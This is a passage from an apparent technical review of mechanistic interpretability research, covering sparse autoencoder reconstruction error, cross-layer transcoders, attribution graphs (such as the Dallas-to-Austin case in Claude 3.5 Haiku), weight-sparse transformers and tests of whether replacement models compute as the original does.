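Engels and colleagues divided the SAE's reconstruction error into three components: features the SAE hasn't learned, mistakes it makes about features it has learned, and a dense remainder that isn't a sparse sum of directions. They attribute the nonlinear part of the error mostly to the SAE's mistakes and the linear part to the other two components. Unlearned features should disappear as the dictionary grows, so the linear error left with an unlimited dictionary would estimate the dense remainder. They extrapolated the trend and found that some linear error would remain.

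One test of this method used an SAE's outputs in place of real activations, because the latents that made up each output were known exactly. The test fed these outputs back into the SAE, with some latents hidden to imitate unlearned features. Noise added to the input imitated the dense remainder, and noise added to the output imitated the SAE's mistakes. The method's estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense remainder and 0.90 for the mistakes. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even without noise. It therefore works only if real activations resemble SAE outputs in the relevant ways, which nobody can check directly.

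Other tests found only modest differences between the two parts. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the SAEs left 59% of the nonlinear part and 54% of the linear part unexplained. The latents learned from the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable.

The SAE's simple encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for the best sparse combination of those directions. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The test is not conclusive, because gradient pursuit is not guaranteed to find the best combination. The learned directions could still be wrong, for instance through absorption or hedging, or there may be no set of directions that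 would work.

Gao and colleagues had already seen signs of an error floor in GPT-4. The formula that best fitted their SAEs' errors has one term that falls as the dictionary grows and another that depends only on the number of active latents. For 128 active latents, it gives an unexplained share of about 23% with 16 million latents and about 18% with an unlimited number. They had not expected this floor, and suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress.

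### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

A 2024 result by Wes Gurnee, which Engels and colleagues discuss, seemed to show that SAEs lose information the model needs. Gurnee replaced activation vectors in GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions between 2.2 and 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did.

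In follow-up work with Jake Mendel and with Daniel Lee, Stefan Heimersheim moved an activation vector along the difference between two randomly chosen activation vectors, instead of in a completely random direction. The SAE errors were no more harmful than these random shifts.

A likely reason is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the later layers respond mainly to the directions with the most variation. Suppose that GPT-2's activations used only 192 of its 768 dimensions and that the model ignored the rest. On average, a quarter of a random error's squared length would lie in the dimensions the model uses, but all of an SAE's error could lie there. If damage is proportional to squared length in those dimensions, the SAE's error could do four times as much damage as a random error of the same size. If this explanation is right, Gurnee's random errors did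 unusually little damage for their size.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE error contain some information that the model uses. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. Researchers who trace a model's computation through SAE latents therefore often include the error as a separate item, called an error node.

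### Which causes fit the hypothesis

Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom listed several possible causes in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). SAEs might be badly trained or have too few active latents, part of the signal might be dense, or the assumptions behind SAEs might be wrong. All four are still possible, but there is now more evidence about each.

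The hypothesis predicts rare features, so they are the easiest cause of reconstruction error to reconcile with it. They can account for the linear error that disappears as dictionaries grow. They don't easily explain a floor, meaning error that remains however large the dictionary gets, but a floor is hard to distinguish from a very slow decline. If a layer represents an enormous number of extremely rare features, each doubling of the dictionary might recover so few of them that the error seems to have stopped falling.

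If the floor came from having too few active latents, that would not contradict the hypothesis either, since the hypothesis doesn't specify how many features are active at once. But the fitted formula for GPT-4 suggests that having too few active latents isn't enough to explain the floor, because increasing their number from 32 to 128 lowers it only from about 20% to 18%.

A dense latent is active on a large share of tokens. In the idealized larger network, few neurons are active at a time, but a handful of exceptions would do little harm to the hypothesis. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues gave always-active features their own dimensions, and a real model could do the same. Hundreds of dense features, however, would take up much of the layer and leave less room for superposition, and the larger network would no longer be highly sparse.

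Some dense latents seem to reflect something real in the model. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who found pairs of dense latents in Gemma Scope that point opposite ways along the dominant direction of variance. Such a pair can represent both positive and negative values of one quantity. In five of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, the SAE had no latent closely aligned with this direction. In all ten, 38 to 106 latents were partly aligned with it, and different seeds produced different ones.

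Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. A standard SAE had been using about 63 of its 64 active latents to reconstruct the massive activations at the tokens where they occurred, so this change freed latents to reconstruct the rest of the activation. Outside the dominant direction, the unexplained variance fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested. One dense direction therefore does not explain most of the error.

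Training can also suppress dense latents. McDougall and colleagues used a penalty that eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The penalty makes the dictionary sparser, but any dense signal remains in the model. Either other latents represent that signal, or it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

Features with several dimensions require a larger change to the hypothesis. In earlier work, Engels and other colleagues found one such feature, a circle representing the days of the week, in the language models Mistral and Llama. A circle doesn't have to cause any reconstruction error, but an SAE that tiles it with latents has fewer left to represent anything else. If the circle is small compared with the rest of the activation vector, each latent used for it reduces the reconstruction error only slightly, so the SAE may leave the circle out.

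If such features were allowed, the idealized larger network would have no definite number of neurons, but the activation vector could still be a sum of contributions from a few active items.

A layer whose activations are not a sum of contributions from individual features would contradict h = Wx. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found an example in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. The networks stored it in "onion-like" layers, where the meaning of a vector depends on its magnitude as well as its direction. It is less clear whether large language models do anything similar. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still listed the search for "truly nonlinear features" as an open problem.

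### One vector, four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used steering vectors to look for nonlinear behaviour in ordinary language models. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more negative in tone. If a direction stands for one feature, adding more of it should strengthen that feature, and adding two directions should combine their effects.

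Hewitt found vectors that don't behave linearly. In the first experiment, he added a single vector at four different strengths, and each strength steered the model towards a different task and none of the other three. One of the tasks was negative sentiment. In the second, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt concludes that people working on interpretability and safety shouldn't assume that directions correspond to features. He accepts that some directions may still behave linearly.

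These experiments concern how a model responds to vectors that Hewitt optimized to produce the effect, while h = Wx describes the activations that arise from ordinary text. Even if h = Wx is exactly right, later neurons can respond to a direction in complicated ways. Suppose that a is the strength of a steering vector and that three neurons in the next layer together compute

ReLU(a − 1) − 2 × ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3).

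The result is 0 up to a = 1, rises to 1 at a = 2, and is 0 again from a = 3 onwards. Several such groups of neurons with different thresholds could trigger a different task at each strength. The idealized larger network also has nonlinear neurons, so it could behave the same way.

Superposition might even make such vectors easier to find. A steering vector can overlap slightly with many feature directions. At a low strength, the neurons' thresholds filter out most of this interference, but more gets through as the strength increases. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* mentions the related criticism that steering by addition can make activations much longer than usual and push them outside the range the model normally encounters.

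Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural. He replies that vectors found by optimization steer better than those from SAEs or from averages of activations, and he sees no reason to call the alternatives more natural. He argues that anyone who disagrees should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples.

Under the hypothesis, one possible definition of a natural direction is a column of W, which is a direction in which ordinary text moves the activations when a particular feature is present. One could check whether ordinary text ever moves them along Hewitt's vector by the four amounts he used. If it does, and the text has a different meaning at each amount, the vector would be strong evidence against h = Wx. If it doesn't, the experiments would still be a reason not to treat a vector's effect at one strength as a guide to its effect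 at another.

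## Replacement models as constructions of a wider sparse network

SAEs describe a layer's activations, but a model that simulates a larger network also has to carry out that network's computation. Researchers have therefore built wide, sparse networks that can run, mostly by replacing a model's MLP layers.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

Suppose an SAE before an MLP layer has a latent for "Dallas", and another SAE after the layer has a latent for "Texas". To find out whether the first activates the second, researchers have to follow the signal through the MLP's neurons. Thousands of them may each contribute a little, in amounts that depend on the rest of the text.

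A transcoder imitates the layer instead. It takes in the vector h that enters the MLP layer and tries to output the vector y that leaves it:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ),  ŷ = W_d f + b.

As with an SAE, training rewards few active latents and a small error, which here is ‖y − ŷ‖². A single latent can now detect "Dallas" with its encoder direction and add "Texas" to the stream with its decoder direction, with none of the model's neurons in between.

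These are also the equations of an MLP layer, with latents in place of neurons. But an MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, while *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries with 32 or more latents per dimension as common. A perfect transcoder would be one layer of a wider, sparser network that computes what the observed layer computes. Not all of its latents need to be new units, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that over half of the latent activity in late layers comes from latents that closely match single neurons.

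### Latents that write to several layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLP layers of a model at once with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let hₖ be the stream vector at layer k, fₖ the latent activations there, and ŷⱼ the approximation of the MLP output at layer j. Then

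fₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖhₖ),

ŷⱼ = D(1→j)f₁ + D(2→j)f₂ + … + D(j→j)fⱼ.

Eₖ holds the encoder directions for layer k, and D(k→j) holds the vectors that layer k's latents add to the MLP output of layer j. JumpReLU outputs its input unchanged if the input exceeds the latent's learned threshold, and outputs zero otherwise. In a three-layer model, a first-layer latent has three output vectors, one for each MLP, and a third-layer latent has one.

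Training minimises

L = Σⱼ ‖yⱼ − ŷⱼ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖fᵢ).

The first sum runs over the layers and the second over all latents in all layers. Here dᵢ is latent i's output vectors joined end to end. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. Including the length of dᵢ in the penalty serves the same purpose as fixing the decoder's columns at length 1 in an SAE.

Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty on a strongly active latent is about λ however strong the activation is. This largely avoids the weakening that an ordinary penalty causes. With λ = 1, c = 2 and an output vector of length 1, a latent that should equal 2 would settle at about 1.999, compared with 1.5 under the ordinary penalty.

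Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for 18L, a research model with 18 layers (17 of which have an MLP), and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The CLTs for 18L had between 300,000 and 10 million latents in total. They trained the largest on about 3 billion tokens, and on average 88 of its latents were active per token, or about one in 110,000. The CLTs for Haiku had up to 30 million latents in total. They trained the largest on about 16 billion tokens, and on average 235 of its latents were active per token, or about one in 130,000.

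A CLT needs a lot of compute because its latents have many output vectors. With 17 layers of equal size, a latent has nine output vectors on average, compared with one in an ordinary transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. They considered the extra compute worthwhile because CLTs give much shorter explanations.

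In many transformers, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, and each layer first rescales it to a standard length. Information written early therefore fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. Separate transcoders need a new latent each time a layer does this. When 18L completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needed only latents in the first layer. With 10 million latents each, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

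However, if the observed model amplifies "Copenhagen" one layer at a time, the CLT leaves out steps that the model takes. The original hypothesis pairs each layer of the observed model with a layer of the larger network. A CLT has additional connections that skip layers, so even a perfect one would differ somewhat from the larger network that Elhage and colleagues imagined.

### Running the replacement

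The replacement model is the observed model with ŷⱼ in place of every MLP output and its attention layers unchanged. The CLT was trained on inputs from the original model, but in the replacement model it receives a stream altered by its own earlier errors. Errors can therefore build up from layer to layer. For 18L, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

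To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the error yⱼ − ŷⱼ at every layer and token, and add these errors back as constants. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales the stream at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one.

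With these changes, the local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. The construction guarantees this match even with a badly trained CLT, whose errors would be larger. The match holds only for this prompt, because another prompt has different errors and attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

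### From activations to a graph

Freezing the attention patterns and rescaling factors makes the direct effects between latents linear. Normally, doubling a latent's activation could change which positions an attention head attends to, or lengthen the residual stream vector so that rescaling shrinks every other latent's contribution. With the patterns and factors fixed, doubling the activation doubles what the latent directly adds to the input of each later latent. The only remaining nonlinear functions are the latents' thresholds.

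The direct effect of a source latent s on a target latent t is then

A(s→t) = f_s × w(s→t),

where f_s is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) adds up all the routes from the source's output vectors to the target's encoder direction, either directly through the stream or through attention heads.

Suppose a latent on the word "Dallas" has activation 4, and an attention head at the last token gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.5. After passing through the head, the latent's output vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the encoder direction of a later latent. If this is the only route between the two latents and the rescaling factor is 1, the direct effect is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If other latents add 0.5, the tokens' starting vectors −0.1 and the errors 0.4, these contributions sum to the later latent's input of 2.0. The errors, which represent what the CLT did not capture, make up a fifth of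 that input.

An attribution graph shows these effects for a whole prompt. Its nodes are the tokens' starting vectors, the active latents, the errors and the most likely next tokens, and its edges are the direct effects. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains where the errors come from. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to compute the graph efficiently using the backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to find how each weight affects the loss. One pass gives all the edges into one node, so researchers repeat it for each target node.

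Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output through all possible paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Suppose a "Texas" latent supplies 40% of the input to a "say Austin" latent, which supplies half of the input to the output "Austin". The influence along this path is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the "Texas" latent also has a direct edge of 0.1 to the output, its total influence is 0.3. With the scaled edges in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is

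B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix.

The pruning keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The pruning uses absolute values, so two large effects that cancel out still count as important.

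### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a companion paper, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using the CLT with 30 million latents. The model completes one of the paper's prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in training.

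Lindsey and colleagues first looked at what activated each latent in the pruned graph, then grouped latents with related meanings and roles. In the resulting diagram, the "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, which activates a group that promotes the word "Austin". In parallel, the word "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals, and this group also supports "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the two-step route through "Texas".

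The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the route by intervening in Haiku itself. They set the latents in one group to a negative multiple of their original activations and measured the effect on the other groups. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, Haiku's answers were no longer capitals.

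The best test swapped the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" latents. They then suppressed the "Texas" latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" latents instead, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized the sentence about Dallas would not be expected to do this. The same swap worked for some places that are not US states, but it required stronger activations.

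During an intervention, Lindsey and colleagues hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. This guarantees that the changes in latents before that layer match the direct effects in the graph, so this match is less informative than changes in the model's answer. They therefore give most weight to the answer.

These experiments are strong evidence that Haiku represents the state and uses it to find the capital, but weaker evidence that any particular latent is a neuron of the larger network, because the researchers changed whole groups of latents at once. They needed groups because single latents are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, although one would expect a latent for saying "during". The successes are also selected, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight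 from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Weights that hold across prompts

Researchers have to compute a new attribution graph for every prompt, whereas the idealized larger network should have fixed weights, as any ordinary network does. Part of the connection between two CLT latents is indeed constant. If latent t is in a later layer than latent s, the constant part is

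V(s→t) = (sum of s's output vectors for the layers before t) · (t's encoder direction).

Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. It covers only the direct route through the residual stream, because the routes through attention heads depend on the prompt.

The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million latents, which form nearly 50 trillion pairs in different layers. Nearly all of these pairs have a nonzero virtual weight, because the latents interact through the observed model's residual stream, where their directions overlap. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, and many were with latents that had no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, they checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the top millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion connected latents that were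 never active together. Some of these pairs might be active together in other text, but the weights look like interference, which the idealized larger network is not supposed to have.

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

V(s→t) × E[f_t f_s] / E[f_t],

where E is the average over many tokens. If two latents are never active together, the result is zero, however large the virtual weight. This made far more of the game latent's connections understandable. But it also gives some extremely small weights a high rank, and it hides inhibition. If one latent always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their connection disappears from the list.

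Another remedy is to look only at latents that are active on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for sums of two numbers below 100, which left 2,931 latents in 18L, and most of the connections between them made sense. In Haiku, for 36 + 59, one group of latents detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and activates latents for sums ending in 5. Other latents estimate the size of the answer, which together with the last digit gives 95.

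Ameisen and colleagues explain why the intermediate latents are needed. A latent's input is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second. Suppose a single latent could detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so that it was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for these two pairs add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would wrongly be active for at least one of those. A latent for one particular pair of digits doesn't have this problem. The same limit applies to the model's own neurons and would apply to those of any larger network built this way, however many it had.

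### Adding attention

The CLT replaces only the MLP layers, and freezing attention hides part of the computation. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why it attended to that name.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) made this step visible. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying their stream vectors through a fixed matrix. If each vector is a sum of latents' directions, the score is a sum over pairs of latents, one from each token, plus terms for biases and errors. With 100 active latents at each token, there are 10,000 pairs, but a few often dominate. In the Sally example, an important contribution came from latents for the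 name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed these latents from the scores for "Sally" in the relevant heads, Haiku predicted other common names for aunts.

Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which heads carry each edge. A signal between latents several layers apart can stay in the stream or pass through a head at every layer. With ten heads per layer, five layers allow 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes. They avoided this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the SAEs don't replace the MLPs, and the effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. The graphs explain more about attention, but they don't come from a wider network that could run in the model's place.

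The research group OpenMOSS kept the transcoders and also replaced the attention layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these "Complete Replacement Models" for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Their graphs have a second kind of node for sparse attention units. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the observed model, by training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. After this training, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens were needed to account for 90% of the attribution.

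### Replacement models outside Anthropic

Anthropic's models are not public, so other researchers needed tools for open ones. Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, a free program that computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs and lets users test the graphs by changing latents. It needs only one prompt and works for models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open tools handled at most 2 billion. It saves memory by keeping most of each transcoder on disk until it is needed. People without a suitable computer can use it through Neuronpedia's website.

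The transcoders must be trained separately. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library that was used to train a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* now includes transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 and some CLTs. Researchers have also applied the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses separate transcoders for each layer of a Gemma 3 model that accepts images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) builds local replacement models for networks that generate images.

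*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) changes how a CLT divides its active latents among layers. Its CLT for Qwen3-8B has about 1.2 million latents in 36 layers. For each token, it keeps the 360 latents with the largest total output, whichever layers they are in. An equal division would give each layer ten, but the trained CLT used about 14 in layer 16 and fewer than one in the last layer. The middle layers are the hardest to imitate, while latents from earlier layers already supply much of the last layers' output. Sharing the active latents across layers lowered the unexplained variance only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%. The reduction in unused latents was larger, from 41% with the JumpReLU method tested in the paper to 3% with Cross-Layer TopK.

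### Training with few weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary, dense model approximates "a much larger untangled sparse network". Instead of extracting such a network from a dense model, the OpenAI researchers trained sparse transformers from the start.

A CLT is sparse in its activations, but almost all its latents are connected. Gao and colleagues mainly restricted the connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. About one in four activations was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places.

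The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of each model that could do it while they held everything else at its average activation. The parts they found in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

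One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one sparse model, the complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the model, one neuron is active for either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The two neurons and the parts of the head used in the circuit have only 41 connections across the whole network, including the circuit's nine. Gao and colleagues could therefore trace this behaviour through the weights, without computing a separate graph for each prompt.

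Another circuit estimates how deeply Python lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the sparse and dense models may use similar methods, though different methods could also produce the same error.

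Making a sparse model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved its predictions and made its circuits simpler. A wider model has more possible positions for each nonzero weight, so the choice of positions can hold more information. But the models are small, with about 2,000 dimensions in the residual stream, and on harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that widths closer to the millions of latents in large SAEs might solve this, or that a little superposition may always be useful.

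*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense one of similar ability, and they do not expect the method to reach the most capable models. A year after that estimate, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes it as difficult to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

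### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model trained on its own gives no evidence about what any particular dense model simulates, so Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Before each attention and MLP layer, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a linear decoder converts them back. The decoder must satisfy h ≈ Wx, where h is the dense activation vector, x is the sparse one, and W is the decoder's weight matrix. Each bridge is effectively an SAE, except that its latents are the residual stream of a working network, whose own weights compute the next x.

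Training rewards accurate conversion in both directions. It also rewards mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions. Each mixed run switches models only once, because a dense model with L layers would allow 2ᴸ combinations of sparse and dense layers, too many to train on when L is large. This method comes closer to the original hypothesis than a CLT does, because the sparse network has to follow the dense one layer by layer.

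Gao and colleagues tested two bridged models, each linked to the same four-layer dense model. In the first, they found a part of the sparse model's stream that distinguishes double quotation marks from single ones. They edited this part as if a double mark were a single one, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the quotation with a single mark then rose steeply. In the second test, they changed a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon, and the dense model's answer moved in the expected direction but less strongly. They chose both signals by hand and call the results preliminary. They propose training a bridged model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception, to make the method practical for larger models.

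## Whether replacement models compute as the original does

A replacement model can match the observed model's output, and even the activation vectors between its layers, without computing them the same way. Similarly, two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and comparing the sorted lists won't show the difference. If the observed model simulates the replacement, the outputs, the activation vectors and the way they are computed should all match, at least approximately.

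### How often the outputs match

The full replacement model for 18L matched the original's next token on only about half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that 18L completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement rose with the number of latents and was higher for the CLT than for separate transcoders for each layer. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gave the figure as about 50%.

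The interpretability company Goodfire trained its own CLT for GPT-2 Small, with about 590,000 latents. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59%, with 79 latents active on average. *DifFRACT* reports a similar result for an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. With all 32 MLP layers replaced, the model produced images that were qualitatively the same as the original's but not identical.

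Agreement can be much higher on other text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but tested it on small sets of prompts from particular tasks. Two models can also agree often because many tokens are easy to predict. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its base model agreed on 61% of next tokens, although neither was trained to imitate the other. An agreement rate therefore means little without a baseline on the same text.

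### Errors between the layers

The largest CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues have an average normalized error of about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku when given the original model's activations. In the full replacement model, these errors build up from layer to layer.

Replacements that reproduce the MLP outputs more accurately do not always preserve the model's predictions better. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs much more accurately. Some of what transcoders reproduce seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

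An imitation can also have accurate activations without computing as the target model does. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* tested for this by running some layers of the target together with some layers of its imitation. Without a "bridging" term in the training objective, the imitation's activations stayed close to the target's, but the mixed models' predictions became much worse.

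### What the error terms hide

The local replacement model's exact match with the original is no evidence that the CLT is right, since the error terms would guarantee it even if the CLT always output 0. Ameisen and colleagues use two more informative scores, which measure how much an attribution graph depends on its error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents and tokens instead of errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

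For one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", the CLT's graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37.

The replacement score is lower because losses multiply along a path. If errors supply 20% of every node's input, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence (0.8²) and a four-step path keeps 41% (0.8⁴). We can roughly estimate each graph's replacement score by treating its completeness score as the share kept at every step. With average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for separate transcoders, this gives 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7), close to the actual scores. Much of the CLT's advantage therefore seems to come from its shorter paths, which are a real advantage only if the observed model's own paths are equally short.

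Errors can dominate the graph on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capital letters, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

Interventions test mechanism better because the error terms no longer guarantee a match. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how the activations of later latents changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graphs predicted was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted order was entirely correct.

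This is good evidence that the graphs identify important connections, but the test is fairly easy to pass. As in the Dallas experiments, holding some MLP outputs fixed makes some direct effects match automatically. A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size.

In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the activations of the original and local replacement models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so these figures are what we would expect if the local model got the effect's size right but its direction partly wrong.

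The mismatch grew considerably across later layers, and effect sizes could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the local model does not recalculate the factors that rescale the residual stream.

Larger dictionaries reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, but their responses to interventions were slightly less faithful in direction and had worse errors in size. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, because larger CLTs should respond more like the model if they are approaching the network that the model simulates. The training objective could explain the result, though, since it rewards accuracy and sparsity on ordinary text but not correct responses to interventions.

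### The same values by a different route

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism. The original layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate with two ReLU neurons, and a transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, with ones in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent, with no counterpart in the original layer, that detects this input and produces the whole output.

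The pressure for sparsity favors the extra latent because the repeated input would otherwise activate three latents. Olah found that such latents form when both the repetition and the pressure for sparsity are strong enough.

In a simplified version, inputs are never negative, and the special latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds its activation to all three outputs. The latent for the first coordinate now computes ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), and the other two change in the same way. On (1, 1, 1), only the special latent is active, and on (1, 0, 0), only the first coordinate's latent is active. The output is correct in both cases. But on (1, 1, 0), the transcoder gives (½, ½, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If such inputs are rare in training, the average error can be tiny.

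One remedy is to train the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At (1, 1, 1), a small increase in x₁ changes only the first output of the original layer, but it changes all three outputs of the transcoder. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the special latent disappeared, although some other latents were still slightly wrong.

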